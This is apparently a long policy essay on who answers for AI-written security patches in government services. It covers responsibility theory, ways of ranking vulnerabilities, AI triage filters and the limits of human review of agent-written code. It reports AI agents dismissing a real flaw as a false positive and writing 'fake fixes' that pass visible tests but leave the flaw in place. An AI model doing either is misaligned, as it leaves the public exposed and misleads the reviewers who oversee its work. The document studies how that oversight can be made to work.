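Philosophers and social scientists have described several ways responsibility can get lost or end up with the wrong person. Three of these come up often in discussions of automation, and they apply to AI-written patches to different degrees.

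Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual solutions, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everybody. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

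In his later article, he concedes that this has limits, since the harm can exceed everything the individuals did wrong. He therefore proposes appointing named overseers, who monitor how the organisation works and answer for correcting it. He gives the example of the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It reported that "information was not shared", so reformers could not tell whose job to redesign.

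The problem of many hands applies well to AI-written patches. One official buys the tool, an engineer configures the agent, a developer approves the patch and a service owner accepts the risk. The AI is a further contributor that cannot answer for itself, but the problem is much older than AI. The Home Office's wording is weak here because, even if the "team" keeps full accountability, a forum still has to decide whom to question. Bovens thinks it is rarely fair to make any one member answer for the whole group, except in small bodies such as cabinets, because members contribute so unequally. A team therefore needs a named person to answer for each decision.

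With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator what to expect. The operator answers for using the machine, and the manufacturer answers if it departs from the manual. Matthias argues that this division breaks down when a machine keeps learning after delivery, which leaves a responsibility gap. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Since Matthias considers control a condition of responsibility, he concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible.

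Matthias's argument doesn't fit a patch that somebody reads before release. The model may be as unpredictable as the lift, but its patch is fixed text that the approver can inspect line by line. Matthias accepts that programmers answer for conventional programs because people can inspect and correct them. His gap would better describe an agent that wrote and released patches that nobody read. Even then, somebody would have decided to let it do so, and some philosophers argue that harm from AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few.

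Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) warns that a human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor. Their control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so they judged it from a tank that stayed full, which misled them. News coverage focused on human error. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, American reports focused on the pilots, who had mishandled the aircraft when ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot cut out. Airbus already knew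 about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and the manufacturer had already been found at fault by the time the accidents became public.

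An approver's position is more like the pilots'. A developer whose name appears beside "approved" is easy to find and seems to have been in control. But Elish's term applies only to misplaced blame. An approver who had the authority, knowledge, time and freedom to reject a patch, and approved it unread, deserves criticism. If the approver had only two minutes to review it, the signature mostly protects whoever set that pace. Elish relies on a few famous accidents and largely American press coverage, which show that blame can be misplaced in this way but not how often it is.

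### A patch that stops payments

In a hypothetical case, a model finds that a benefits payment system accepts malformed bank details, which an attacker could use to corrupt its records. The model's patch rejects any account reference that contains letters. The tests pass, a developer approves the patch, and it goes live. Some savings institutions give customers references that contain letters, so 4,000 people receive no money the next day.

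The developer answers to a technical manager for the quality of the review, including whether they checked which references are valid. If the developer had sixty patches to approve that afternoon, the manager answers to the service owner for the workload. The service owner answers to the department's senior officials for releasing the patch the day before a payment run, and for how quickly the claimants got their money. The minister answers to the legislature for the failure as a whole. The department answers to the claimants, through its complaints process, an ombudsman or the courts, for putting things right. What the model's supplier owes the department depends on their contract.

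These forums may disagree because each applies its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. An auditor might ask why the patch took nine days, while a legislator asks why the department rushed it.

### A flaw that the AI dismisses

Suppose an agent examines the letters page and closes the finding as a false positive because the page checks that visitors have logged in. Eight months later, a man uses the flaw to find his former partner's new address.

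No one approved the dismissal of this finding. The Home Office requires approval before AI-assisted output reaches the live system, and a dismissed finding never reaches it. Western Australia's proposed rule would probably cover the dismissal, since closing a finding is a decision and a person would have to review it. In Alberta, the business area would be accountable for the dismissal, but the policy would not have required anyone to look at it.

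The official who allowed the agent to close findings on its own should answer for that choice to the service owner and the department's senior officials. They could reasonably ask what evidence the official had that the agent's dismissals were reliable, and whether anyone had checked a sample. If a person confirmed this dismissal, that person answers to their manager for the check. The department answers to the woman for exposing her address.

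Of the three cases, this one is closest to Matthias's gap, because nobody saw the agent's mistake or could have predicted it. But anyone who runs a triage system should know that it will sometimes reject a real flaw, and Thompson expects officials to prepare for common faults of this kind.

### A flaw that nobody has time to fix

In the last case, a central government unit finds the letters flaw and reports it to the department. Only two developers there know the site well, and both are busy with changes that a new law requires by April, so the flaw is still unfixed three months later.

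The Apache Software Foundation's scan of its own code shows how an organisation can assign finding and fixing problems to different people. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how two central teams used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its repositories over three days in August 2026. The foundation supports open-source projects, each run by a committee and many maintained by volunteers. Before the scan, 75 committees described what their software had to protect and which risks they had deliberately left out of scope. The central security team checked each description against the code.

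Sensitive findings then went privately to the committee running the affected project, and critical ones came with a separately reviewed draft patch. Each committee decides what a finding means for its code and fixes it on its own timetable. In effect, the central teams answer for the quality of the reports, and the committees answer for what happens next. The foundation does not say how many findings or fixes there were, so it is unclear from its account how often a committee lacked the time to act.

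Government can divide the work in the same way, but it can't choose its timing as freely. A volunteer committee can delay fixing a flaw, and users who object can often switch to other software, which benefits claimants cannot do. A drafted patch would save the department some work, but one of its two developers would still have to review it.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility for the delay in this case is fragmented. The central unit answers to the senior official who oversees it for the accuracy of the report, for getting it to the right person and for following up when nothing happened. The service owner answers to the head of the department for reducing the danger in the meantime, perhaps by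 taking the page down, and for asking plainly for more staff. The head of the department answers to the minister, and through the minister to the legislature, if the request arrived and nobody moved any staff or money. The two developers have little to answer for, because they were doing the work their managers had assigned.

The central unit's report of a flaw could turn the service owner into a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. If an attacker uses the flaw, the central unit can prove that it warned the owner, but the owner may have no record of asking for staff and being refused. A written request and a written answer would provide that record.

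Thompson observes that the people who know about a defect often lack the power to fix it, while those with the power may not know about it. His remedy would be a named overseer above both the central unit and the department, who follows each finding until somebody fixes it or formally accepts the risk. The overseer would need the power to move staff or money, since otherwise they would be one more person who knows about the defect but can't fix it. Until more staff or money arrives, the service owner has to decide which flaw to assign to the two developers, since there is probably more than one open.

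## Deciding which flaws to fix first

Suppose the department has three open flaws, and its two developers have time to fix only one this week.

The letters flaw lets anyone with an account read other claimants' letters. A second flaw is in a room-booking system on the office network. An attacker who got onto that network could take over the booking server without a password, and somebody has just published code that does it. The server holds only meeting times and has no connection to more important systems. The last flaw is in the publishing software behind the department's news site. An attacker who tricks an editor into clicking a link can change pages in the editor's name, and criminals have already done this to other organisations.

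Security teams commonly rank flaws by technical severity, likelihood of exploitation, evidence of past exploitation, or consequences for the service and its users. Each measure produces a different order.

### Four measures and four orders

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10. The person scoring a flaw chooses from fixed options, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how much private data the attack exposes. Each option has a number, and a published formula combines them. In version 3.1, which many organisations still use, the letters flaw scores as follows:

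- Ease of attack: 8.22 × 0.85 (works over a network) × 0.77 (simple to do) × 0.62 (needs an account) × 0.85 (needs no click from a victim) ≈ 2.84
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 (serious loss of confidentiality) ≈ 3.60

The total is about 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5. If the scorer had judged the loss of confidentiality to be low, the result would have been 4.3, so the score depends heavily on judgement even though it looks precise. The booking flaw scores 9.8 and the news flaw 6.1. An organisation can adjust a score for its own circumstances, but the base score does not reflect who uses the service.

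The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the estimates daily. A machine-learning model trained on past attacks produces them from facts such as the flaw's age and whether attack code is public. In this example, the booking flaw gets 40% and the news flaw 10%. The letters flaw gets no estimate, because EPSS covers only flaws in the CVE catalogue, a public list mostly of flaws in widely used software. The catalogue rarely includes flaws in code that a department wrote for itself.

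CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. CISA adds a flaw if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. The catalogue is far smaller than the US database of all publicly known flaws, which had more than 160,000 entries according to *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that created the catalogue. Of the three flaws, only the news flaw is in the catalogue.

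Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* lists the inputs. An analyst records whether attacks are under way or attack code is public, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and whether the attack gives the attacker partial or total control. The analyst also rates the effect on the organisation's mission and people's well-being as low, medium or high. The answers lead to "Track" (fix at the normal pace), "Attend" (fix sooner) or "Act" (fix as soon as possible). CISA's tree also has a grade between "Track" and "Attend".

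The letters flaw falls under "Attend" because a simple script could collect the letters and some claimants would be in danger if their addresses leaked. The other two fall under "Track" because neither would do much harm to the public.

| Flaw | CVSS | EPSS (invented) | In KEV | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters page | 6.5 | No estimate | No | Attend |
| Room booking | 9.8 | 40% | No | Track |
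| News site | 6.1 | 10% | Yes | Track |

The booking flaw ranks first by severity and likelihood, although an attack on it would mostly disrupt meetings, and the news flaw ranks first by known exploitation. The letters flaw is the most dangerous of the three, but it ranks first only when somebody considers the consequences. A tool that sorted by EPSS or KEV would put it last because of missing data. This is a serious drawback for AI code review, because much of the code reviewed was written by governments for their own use.

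### The American rule

In June 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt a rule that combines several of these measures. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases a fix's urgency on four facts: whether the public can reach the affected system, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control. Deadlines range from three days to the system's next major upgrade, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a vendor of vulnerability-management software. In CISA's first analysis, at one large agency, 1% of cases fell in the three-day group and over 60% could wait for the next major upgrade.

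Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS. CISA's directive draws on SSVC but omits the question about mission and well-being. A page that let any user read other people's canteen orders would therefore get the same four answers as the letters page. Agencies may fix a flaw before its deadline, so a service owner could still fix the letters page first, but would need a reason from outside the directive.

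The data behind the rule are also incomplete. CISA says it publishes three of the four answers for every CVE and leaves agencies to work out which systems are exposed. But VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found that only 45.8% of CVEs had the SSVC values. The workload is also growing. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, with AI-assisted research driving much of the increase.

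### The case for ignoring most flaws

Jay Gazlay, the CISA official who thinks most vulnerabilities can be ignored, wants proof of a flaw's impact before he orders action. He needs to know whether an attacker could exploit it and which systems it could affect, according to MeriTalk. He urged agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws with demonstrated exploitation. He also said they need a full inventory of their software to tell which flaws affect them.

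Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of vulnerabilities, and that nothing suggests the share is rising. At that rate, they would exploit about 5,000 of the 96,000 flaws forecast for 2026. An agency that tried to patch everything would spend most of its effort on flaws that nobody was going to exploit.

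But a flaw that is safe to ignore today may become dangerous later. Gazlay said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run programs on the machine. Daniel adds that attack code used to take a month or two to appear and now takes hours or days. A decision to ignore a flaw therefore needs a review date.

Evidence of exploitation can also be harder to get for purpose-built government services than for popular software. When attackers exploit a flaw in popular software, they have thousands of possible victims, and one of them will probably notice. The letters page is on only one website, and if a man reads his former partner's letter there, the log may show only that a logged-in user opened a page. Officials who wait for evidence of an attack will therefore tend to rank flaws in these services too low.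 They can largely avoid this by accepting a successful test with dummy accounts as proof that a flaw can be exploited.

### Gold Eagle

CISA also plans to use AI to decide which reports people see. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a national clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, and the government launched it in mid-July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury and CISA run it with other agencies and private companies. It handles flaws in software across the economy, including software that public bodies use.

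According to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE, an older platform for coordinating fixes with the companies and volunteers who maintain the software. A spokesman for the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs VINCE told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and prioritise reports before they reached its coordination centre (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

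It is unclear how much of this is working. In July the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities. In late October, Gazlay said Gold Eagle was still preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI front end to pick out the findings that deserve a closer look. It may have been operating on a small scale between those dates. Neither account includes the number of reports received, passed on or rejected.

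Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the coordination centre lacks the funding for enough analysts. Without them, reports could wait weeks or months, and there would be pressure to make the AI filter stricter. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, was less worried about false reports, because organisations have become much better at sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Both saw some value in the project. Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline now, because without one nobody will be able to tell whether Gold Eagle helped.

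Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and companies may choose not to report flaws. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US immigration agency, pointed out in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the government has said little about legal protection for companies that report flaws in their own products. If those companies don't take part, Gold Eagle's ranking will depend on which companies report as well as on how dangerous the flaws are.

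### What a filter discards

Suppose an AI scan produces 1,000 findings, of which 100 are real. A filter correctly classifies 90% of the real findings and 90% of the false ones.

| | Passed to staff | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| False findings | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

With the filter, staff read 180 findings instead of 1,000, and half of the 180 are real, compared with one in ten before. But the filter also discards ten real flaws that no person sees. If a clearinghouse received 300,000 reports with the same proportions, the filter would discard 3,000 real flaws.

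The official who approved the filter is accountable for the ten flaws it missed, as with the earlier finding about the letters, which an agent dismissed. The filter's error rate made the number predictable, so by approving it the official accepted about ten unseen flaws on behalf of the public.

The official also chose how strict to make the filter. A more cautious setting might pass 99 of the 100 real flaws along with 360 of the false ones, leaving staff with 459 findings to read. If each finding took 20 minutes to check, this setting would take 93 more hours and catch nine more flaws, or roughly ten hours per extra flaw. That time is well spent if one of the nine exposes the addresses of people in hiding, but hard to justify if they all affect room bookings.

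Officials don't start with a reliable error rate, but they can estimate it by having people check a random sample of the discarded findings. If staff checked 50 of the 820, they would have about an even chance of finding none of the ten real flaws. Finding none in a sample of 50 would also be consistent with nearly 50 missed flaws among the 820. If they checked 200, the chance of finding none of the ten would fall to about 6%. A team can also mix known real flaws into the findings and count how many the filter discards, although the filter may do better on textbook examples than on unusual ones.

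A person should do at least some of this checking, because a second copy of the same model may repeat the first one's mistake, particularly if neither has the caseworkers' manual. Random checks are not enough for services where a single missed flaw could put someone in danger. For those services, a public body could require a person to look at every discarded finding.

### Downgrading a flaw and accepting its risk

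A filter can also lower a real flaw's rank. The British agent did so because there was a backup mechanism, which is a good reason only as long as the backup works. If the register says only "low", the next engineer may not know that removing the backup would make the flaw dangerous again. The entry should therefore include the old and new ranks, the reason for the change, the evidence, and what would require the rank to be reconsidered. Under the American directive, deadlines similarly change when the facts do. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the example of taking a system off the internet, which can change its deadline.

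Closing a finding as false, downgrading it and accepting its risk can all leave the same flaw unpatched, but they are different decisions. The first two rest on factual claims that there is no flaw or that the danger is small. A model can generate such claims, and a person can check them. Accepting a risk means admitting that the flaw is real and deciding to leave the public exposed to it for now. Someone has to answer for that decision, so a model should not make it. A contractor should not make it either, because the public body should decide how much danger claimants face.

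The service owner is the obvious person to accept a risk that affects only their service. But the owner also has a reason to accept too much risk, because a repair uses the service's budget while a leak mainly harms claimants. A public body could therefore require a second signature from a senior official if a flaw could endanger people or spread to other services. Each record of acceptance should include a named person, the reason, any compensating control and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, the acceptance can remain in force after everyone who remembers the reason for it has left.

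According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, CISA tells agencies to contact it when a patch is very hard to apply, but its guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch. An agency with such a flaw can add a compensating control or switch the service off. If it does neither, it has accepted the risk, even if no one has signed off on it.

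The directive's lowest category lets an agency leave flaws until the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which in effect accepts the risk in advance. This sensibly saves effort on a system that is upgraded every year. But government also runs programs with no upgrade planned, and the Albertan subsidy portal that Claude replaced was about 25 years old. On a system like that, flaws marked "fix on upgrade" may never be fixed. A service owner who uses the category should have to give the upgrade date or sign an ordinary acceptance of the risk.

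### Is ranking a technical matter?

Many people would leave ranking to security specialists, for good reasons. Specialists can tell whether an attack would work, while most ministers and service owners can't. Using one rule for all services also stops each owner from insisting that their own comes first. And an official with a say in the ranking might put an embarrassing flaw ahead of a more dangerous one.

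These are good arguments for letting specialists establish the facts. But the order of the three flaws changed with the measure used, even though the facts about them stayed the same. Somebody had to decide whether a claimant's safety counts for more than the department's news pages. That decision determines whose service stays exposed for longer, and claimants can fairly expect an answer from someone with public authority.

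Officials also decide what to do when facts are missing. Gazlay wants proof before he orders a fix, which protects scarce staff time. By contrast, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government, requires suppliers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the suppliers have evidence otherwise. This protects agencies from suppliers that avoid investigating. Both defaults are reasonable where they apply, but technical data alone can't settle who should bear the risk when facts are missing.

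An official should therefore decide which harms count as serious, how much weight they get, what to assume when evidence is missing and how many real flaws a filter may discard. A model can apply much of the rest of the criteria. It can check whether a system is reachable from the internet, look up flaws in the KEV catalogue, test an attack on a safe copy, group duplicate reports and propose a rank with supporting evidence.

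The effect on users falls between the two. A model could use the code's references to addresses to suggest that the letters page holds sensitive data, but someone still has to tell it that some claimants are in hiding. The service owner should provide such information once for the whole service, before a scan begins, so that the model can use it for every finding. The Apache committees did something similar when they described what their software had to protect.

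Departments can still game written criteria. Denis Calderone, of the security firm Suzu Labs, asked in Infosecurity Magazine who will make sure that agencies carry out real risk assessments instead of ticking a box, given the cuts to CISA's staff and budget. A department that is short of developers has a reason to rate its flaws as minor. One fairly easy check is to list, for each service, how long its flaws have been open and how many the department has downgraded. If the same small service comes last every quarter, the official who set the criteria should have to explain why.

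## Whether human approval still works at volume

After a flaw has been ranked and an AI system has drafted a patch, a person usually has to approve the patch before it is released. The Home Office standard and Western Australia's proposed rule both depend on this step. It protects the public only if the approver considers the patch carefully, and an AI system can write patches much faster than anyone can consider them.

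### What makes approval meaningful

A signature shows only that someone with the right permissions approved the patch. Approval is meaningful only if the approver understands the patch, has time to examine it, is independent of whoever produced it and has the power to refuse it. Understanding, time and the power to refuse also make it fair to hold the approver accountable. Independence matters because people tend to overlook their own mistakes.

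An approver who understands the patch to the letters page can explain why the old code leaked letters and whom the new check might wrongly block. With enough time, the approver can test the check by logging in as a dummy relative. An independent approver is someone who did not prompt the agent and who reads both the code and the agent's summary of it.

Human review of agent-written code is often not independent. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed public activity on GitHub. For 40.1% of the pull requests that agents wrote, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. The figure for pull requests written by people was 21.5%. They add that the comparison can reverse if that developer is counted as an independent reviewer. A public body should count the developer as the author, because the developer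 already has a view of what the patch is supposed to do.

Official guidance tends to cover what reviewers should check without setting conditions for the review. Defra, the UK's environment ministry, tells developers on its *Security* page to review AI-generated code for common vulnerabilities, look for embedded passwords, run a scanner and take care with code such as encryption. The page sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many changes one person may approve in a day.

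### Measuring approval

Alberta's case showed that a team can't tell from a low rejection rate alone whether the patches are good or the reviewers are careless. The team can test its reviewers with planted errors, as it can test a filter, provided it blocks the faulty patches from going live.

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, or 60%, and over the same period reject 60 of 1,000 real patches for genuine faults. If real faults are as hard to spot as planted ones, about 100 of the patches were faulty (60 ÷ 0.6), and about 40 of those went live. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted faults. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so between 15 and 90 faulty patches could have gone live.

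Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, use hidden tests to catch "fake fixes", which pass the tests that the developer can see but leave the vulnerability in place. The hidden tests attack the flaw by a different route. In their pilot, eight PhD students repaired flaws with and without an AI model's help. The pilot found two fake fixes, both from people working without AI, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. A public body could still use the method by running hidden tests on patches that its reviewers have already approved.

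Review time is most useful for showing that a proper review was impossible. A developer who approves 60 patches in four hours has spent an average of at most four minutes on each. A long review time is much weaker evidence of a proper review, since a pull request can sit open while the reviewer is away.

Reversals after release reveal faults that users notice. If a patch locks out relatives, they phone the helpline and the team rolls it back. A fake fix leaves the service working as before, so nobody complains or reverses it. For security patches, a low reversal rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are catching bad patches.

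### How often a passing patch is wrong

Review would matter less if automated tests caught nearly every bad patch. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, gives some idea of how many they miss. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in open-source software without human help.

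The organisers inspected the patches by hand afterwards. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that they wanted patches that were correct, not just plausible. A plausible patch stops the known attack and passes the functional tests. The top-scoring team reports in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that it submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and received points for 31, so about a quarter earned nothing. The organisers did not disclose their detailed results, so the team could not tell which patches had failed.

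The scoring rules may have made this rate worse than it would be in ordinary work. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system that was right half the time lost just 6% of its points on a project, so teams had a reason to submit patches they doubted. The organisers had also written most of the flaws, modelling them on old ones.

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) reports a test of AI-written security patches in which 24.8% were fully correct. Just over half failed on both security and functionality, and ordinary tests would probably stop most of those. Another 10.3% kept the software working but left it insecure, which is about 29% of all the patches that kept it working (10.3 out of 35.1). That share is close to the competition figure, though this may be a coincidence.

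Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they also make it easier to produce more patches. If the error rate halves while the number of patches triples, reviewers have to catch 50% more bad patches.

### What reviewers let through

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) studied how open-source projects handle such patches. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 675 security-related pull requests from 33,596 that AI agents had made before August 2025. Maintainers merged 52.4% of the 675 and closed 32.4%, and the rest were still open. The researchers ran Semgrep, a scanner that one of the British teams also used, on the code before and after each change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change added at least one weakness that Semgrep flagged.

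Merge rates calculated from their breakdown by agent and outcome suggest that review did almost nothing to screen out the flagged changes. Of the pull requests that had been merged or closed, maintainers had merged 51 of the 80 with a flagged weakness (64%) and 303 of the 493 without one (61%).

Semgrep raises false alarms, though, and some maintainers may have looked at a warning and correctly ignored it. Rabbi and colleagues also had no comparable set of human-written patches. Many closures were not judgements about the code. Maintainers gave no reason for 38.8% of them, and another 12.3% followed a period of inactivity. An open-source project can let an unwanted pull request expire, but a public body that does so still has a vulnerable service. Public bodies should at least require a reason for each rejection, so that someone can write a better patch.

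Researchers disagree about whether people are reviewing more or less of what agents write. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers the public repositories of 224 organisations involved in AI, reports that AI pull requests were typically reviewed less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The two analyses cover different projects, and the second counts only formal reviews by someone other than the author, which is closer to what a public body needs.

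### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on volume comes from a business. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

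| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but they are unlikely to have read the additional changes just as carefully and found no more to say.

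The company's code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. The figures therefore can't show whether the lost reviews had been catching little or had been catching faults, such as fake fixes, that do not lead to quick reversals.

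The company had no limit on AI spending and many new repositories, so it was unusually well placed to benefit from AI. AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Developers who maintain old government systems might therefore produce fewer extra changes than the company's did. But a central scan can send a department hundreds of patches whether or not its own developers use AI, and the department's reviewers would face the same problem.

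### Automation bias or too little time?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, could explain the silent approvals, but so could a shortage of time. More staff would help reviewers who are too busy, but might do little for those who trust the AI too much.

There is good evidence of time pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviews with 24 others. In the survey, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

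Among the developers asked about AI review tools, 46% said that at least half the time they feared their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. They reported useful remedies for the other main problems with these tools, but none for overreliance. Because these are self-reports from people who chose to answer, they are better evidence of what developers worry about than of how many errors reviewers miss.

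Biolo and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on writing code that had similar results. People with AI assistants tended to write less secure code while feeling more confident about it, and overreliance persisted despite explicit warnings. But writing code with an assistant is a different task from approving a finished patch. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less over time. That could be bias or reasonable trust in an agent with a good record.

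An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same faulty patches and equal time, but tell only one group that an AI reviewer had found no problems. If that group caught fewer faults, bias would be the cause. If both groups caught many more when given twice as long, lack of time would be the larger problem. Meanwhile, a public body can easily guard against bias by having approvers record their own view of a patch before they see the AI's.

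### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose a team can review 50 patches a week. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a patch's arrival to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (weekly capacity − weekly arrivals) weeks. The average number of patches waiting or under review is that time multiplied by weekly arrivals.

| Patches arriving per week | Average time | Patches waiting or under review |
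|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 week (half a working day) | 4 |
| 45 | 0.2 week (one working day) | 9 |
| 48 | 0.5 week (two and a half days) | 24 |
| 49 | 1 week (five working days) | 49 |

Going from 40 patches to 49 adds less than a quarter to the work but makes the wait ten times longer, because a team that is nearly always busy has almost no spare time to catch up after a bad day. Above 50 patches, the backlog grows without limit.

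The model assumes that patches arrive one at a time and at random, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary randomly around a fixed average, and that the team works through a single queue in order, as one reviewer would. An AI scan can break the first assumption by delivering its patches all at once. If 400 arrive on a Monday, on top of the usual 40 a week, a patch that arrives on Tuesday waits about eight weeks unless somebody moves it up the queue. The team can review only ten more patches a week than usually arrive, so the backlog takes 40 weeks to clear.

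Bensing and Edwards (2026), in *Beyond the IDE*, use queueing theory to argue that governance (verification, security review and approval) now limits how fast organisations can deliver software. They warn against putting ten times the input through an unchanged process. In this example, a team that can review 50 patches a week would receive 400, so the backlog would grow by 350 every week. They want organisations to increase their verification capacity instead of slowing development.

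A backlog may never appear, because reviewers can speed up. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who reported a median of about three hours of review a week. At that rate, a team of five has 15 hours a week, or 18 minutes for each of 50 patches. If 100 patches arrive, the team can still finish every week by spending nine minutes on each, and a manager who watches only the length of the queue would see no problem. The company that He and colleagues studied also kept pace partly by letting some work bypass human reviewers. A public body should therefore set a minimum review time for each type of patch, use it to calculate how many patches its staff can review, and treat that number as a limit.

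### Ways to reduce the load

When arrivals are close to capacity, small changes in either help a great deal. If arrivals fall from 49 a week to 44, the average time drops from five working days to less than one. Raising capacity from 50 a week to 55 instead has the same effect.

The best place to start is probably to send reviewers fewer and better findings. A public body can require a successful test attack before anyone drafts a patch, and a test that fails on the old code and passes on the patched code. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, more developers ranked an expectation that authors review their own work before submitting it among their two most helpful remedies than any other option. If an agent wrote the code, a named developer would have to do that review. However, a stricter filter also discards more real flaws.

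More staff would help, but new reviewers need time to learn a service. Someone who joined last month can check that the letters patch runs, but probably won't know that relatives may act for claimants.

It is better to scan at full speed and draft only as many patches as reviewers can handle than to slow the scanning. Slower scanning costs almost nothing, and a public body usually controls when it scans its own code, but a flaw is dangerous whether or not the department has found it, and outsiders can scan published code as often as they like. Scanning at full speed lets the department find its worst flaws early and add compensating controls until they are patched.

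AI reviewers could help with the volume because they have no weekly limit on how much they can review, and they do find faults. Of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews. However, developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because the busiest people are the most likely to adopt it. Over half said that its comments missed important issues at least half the time.

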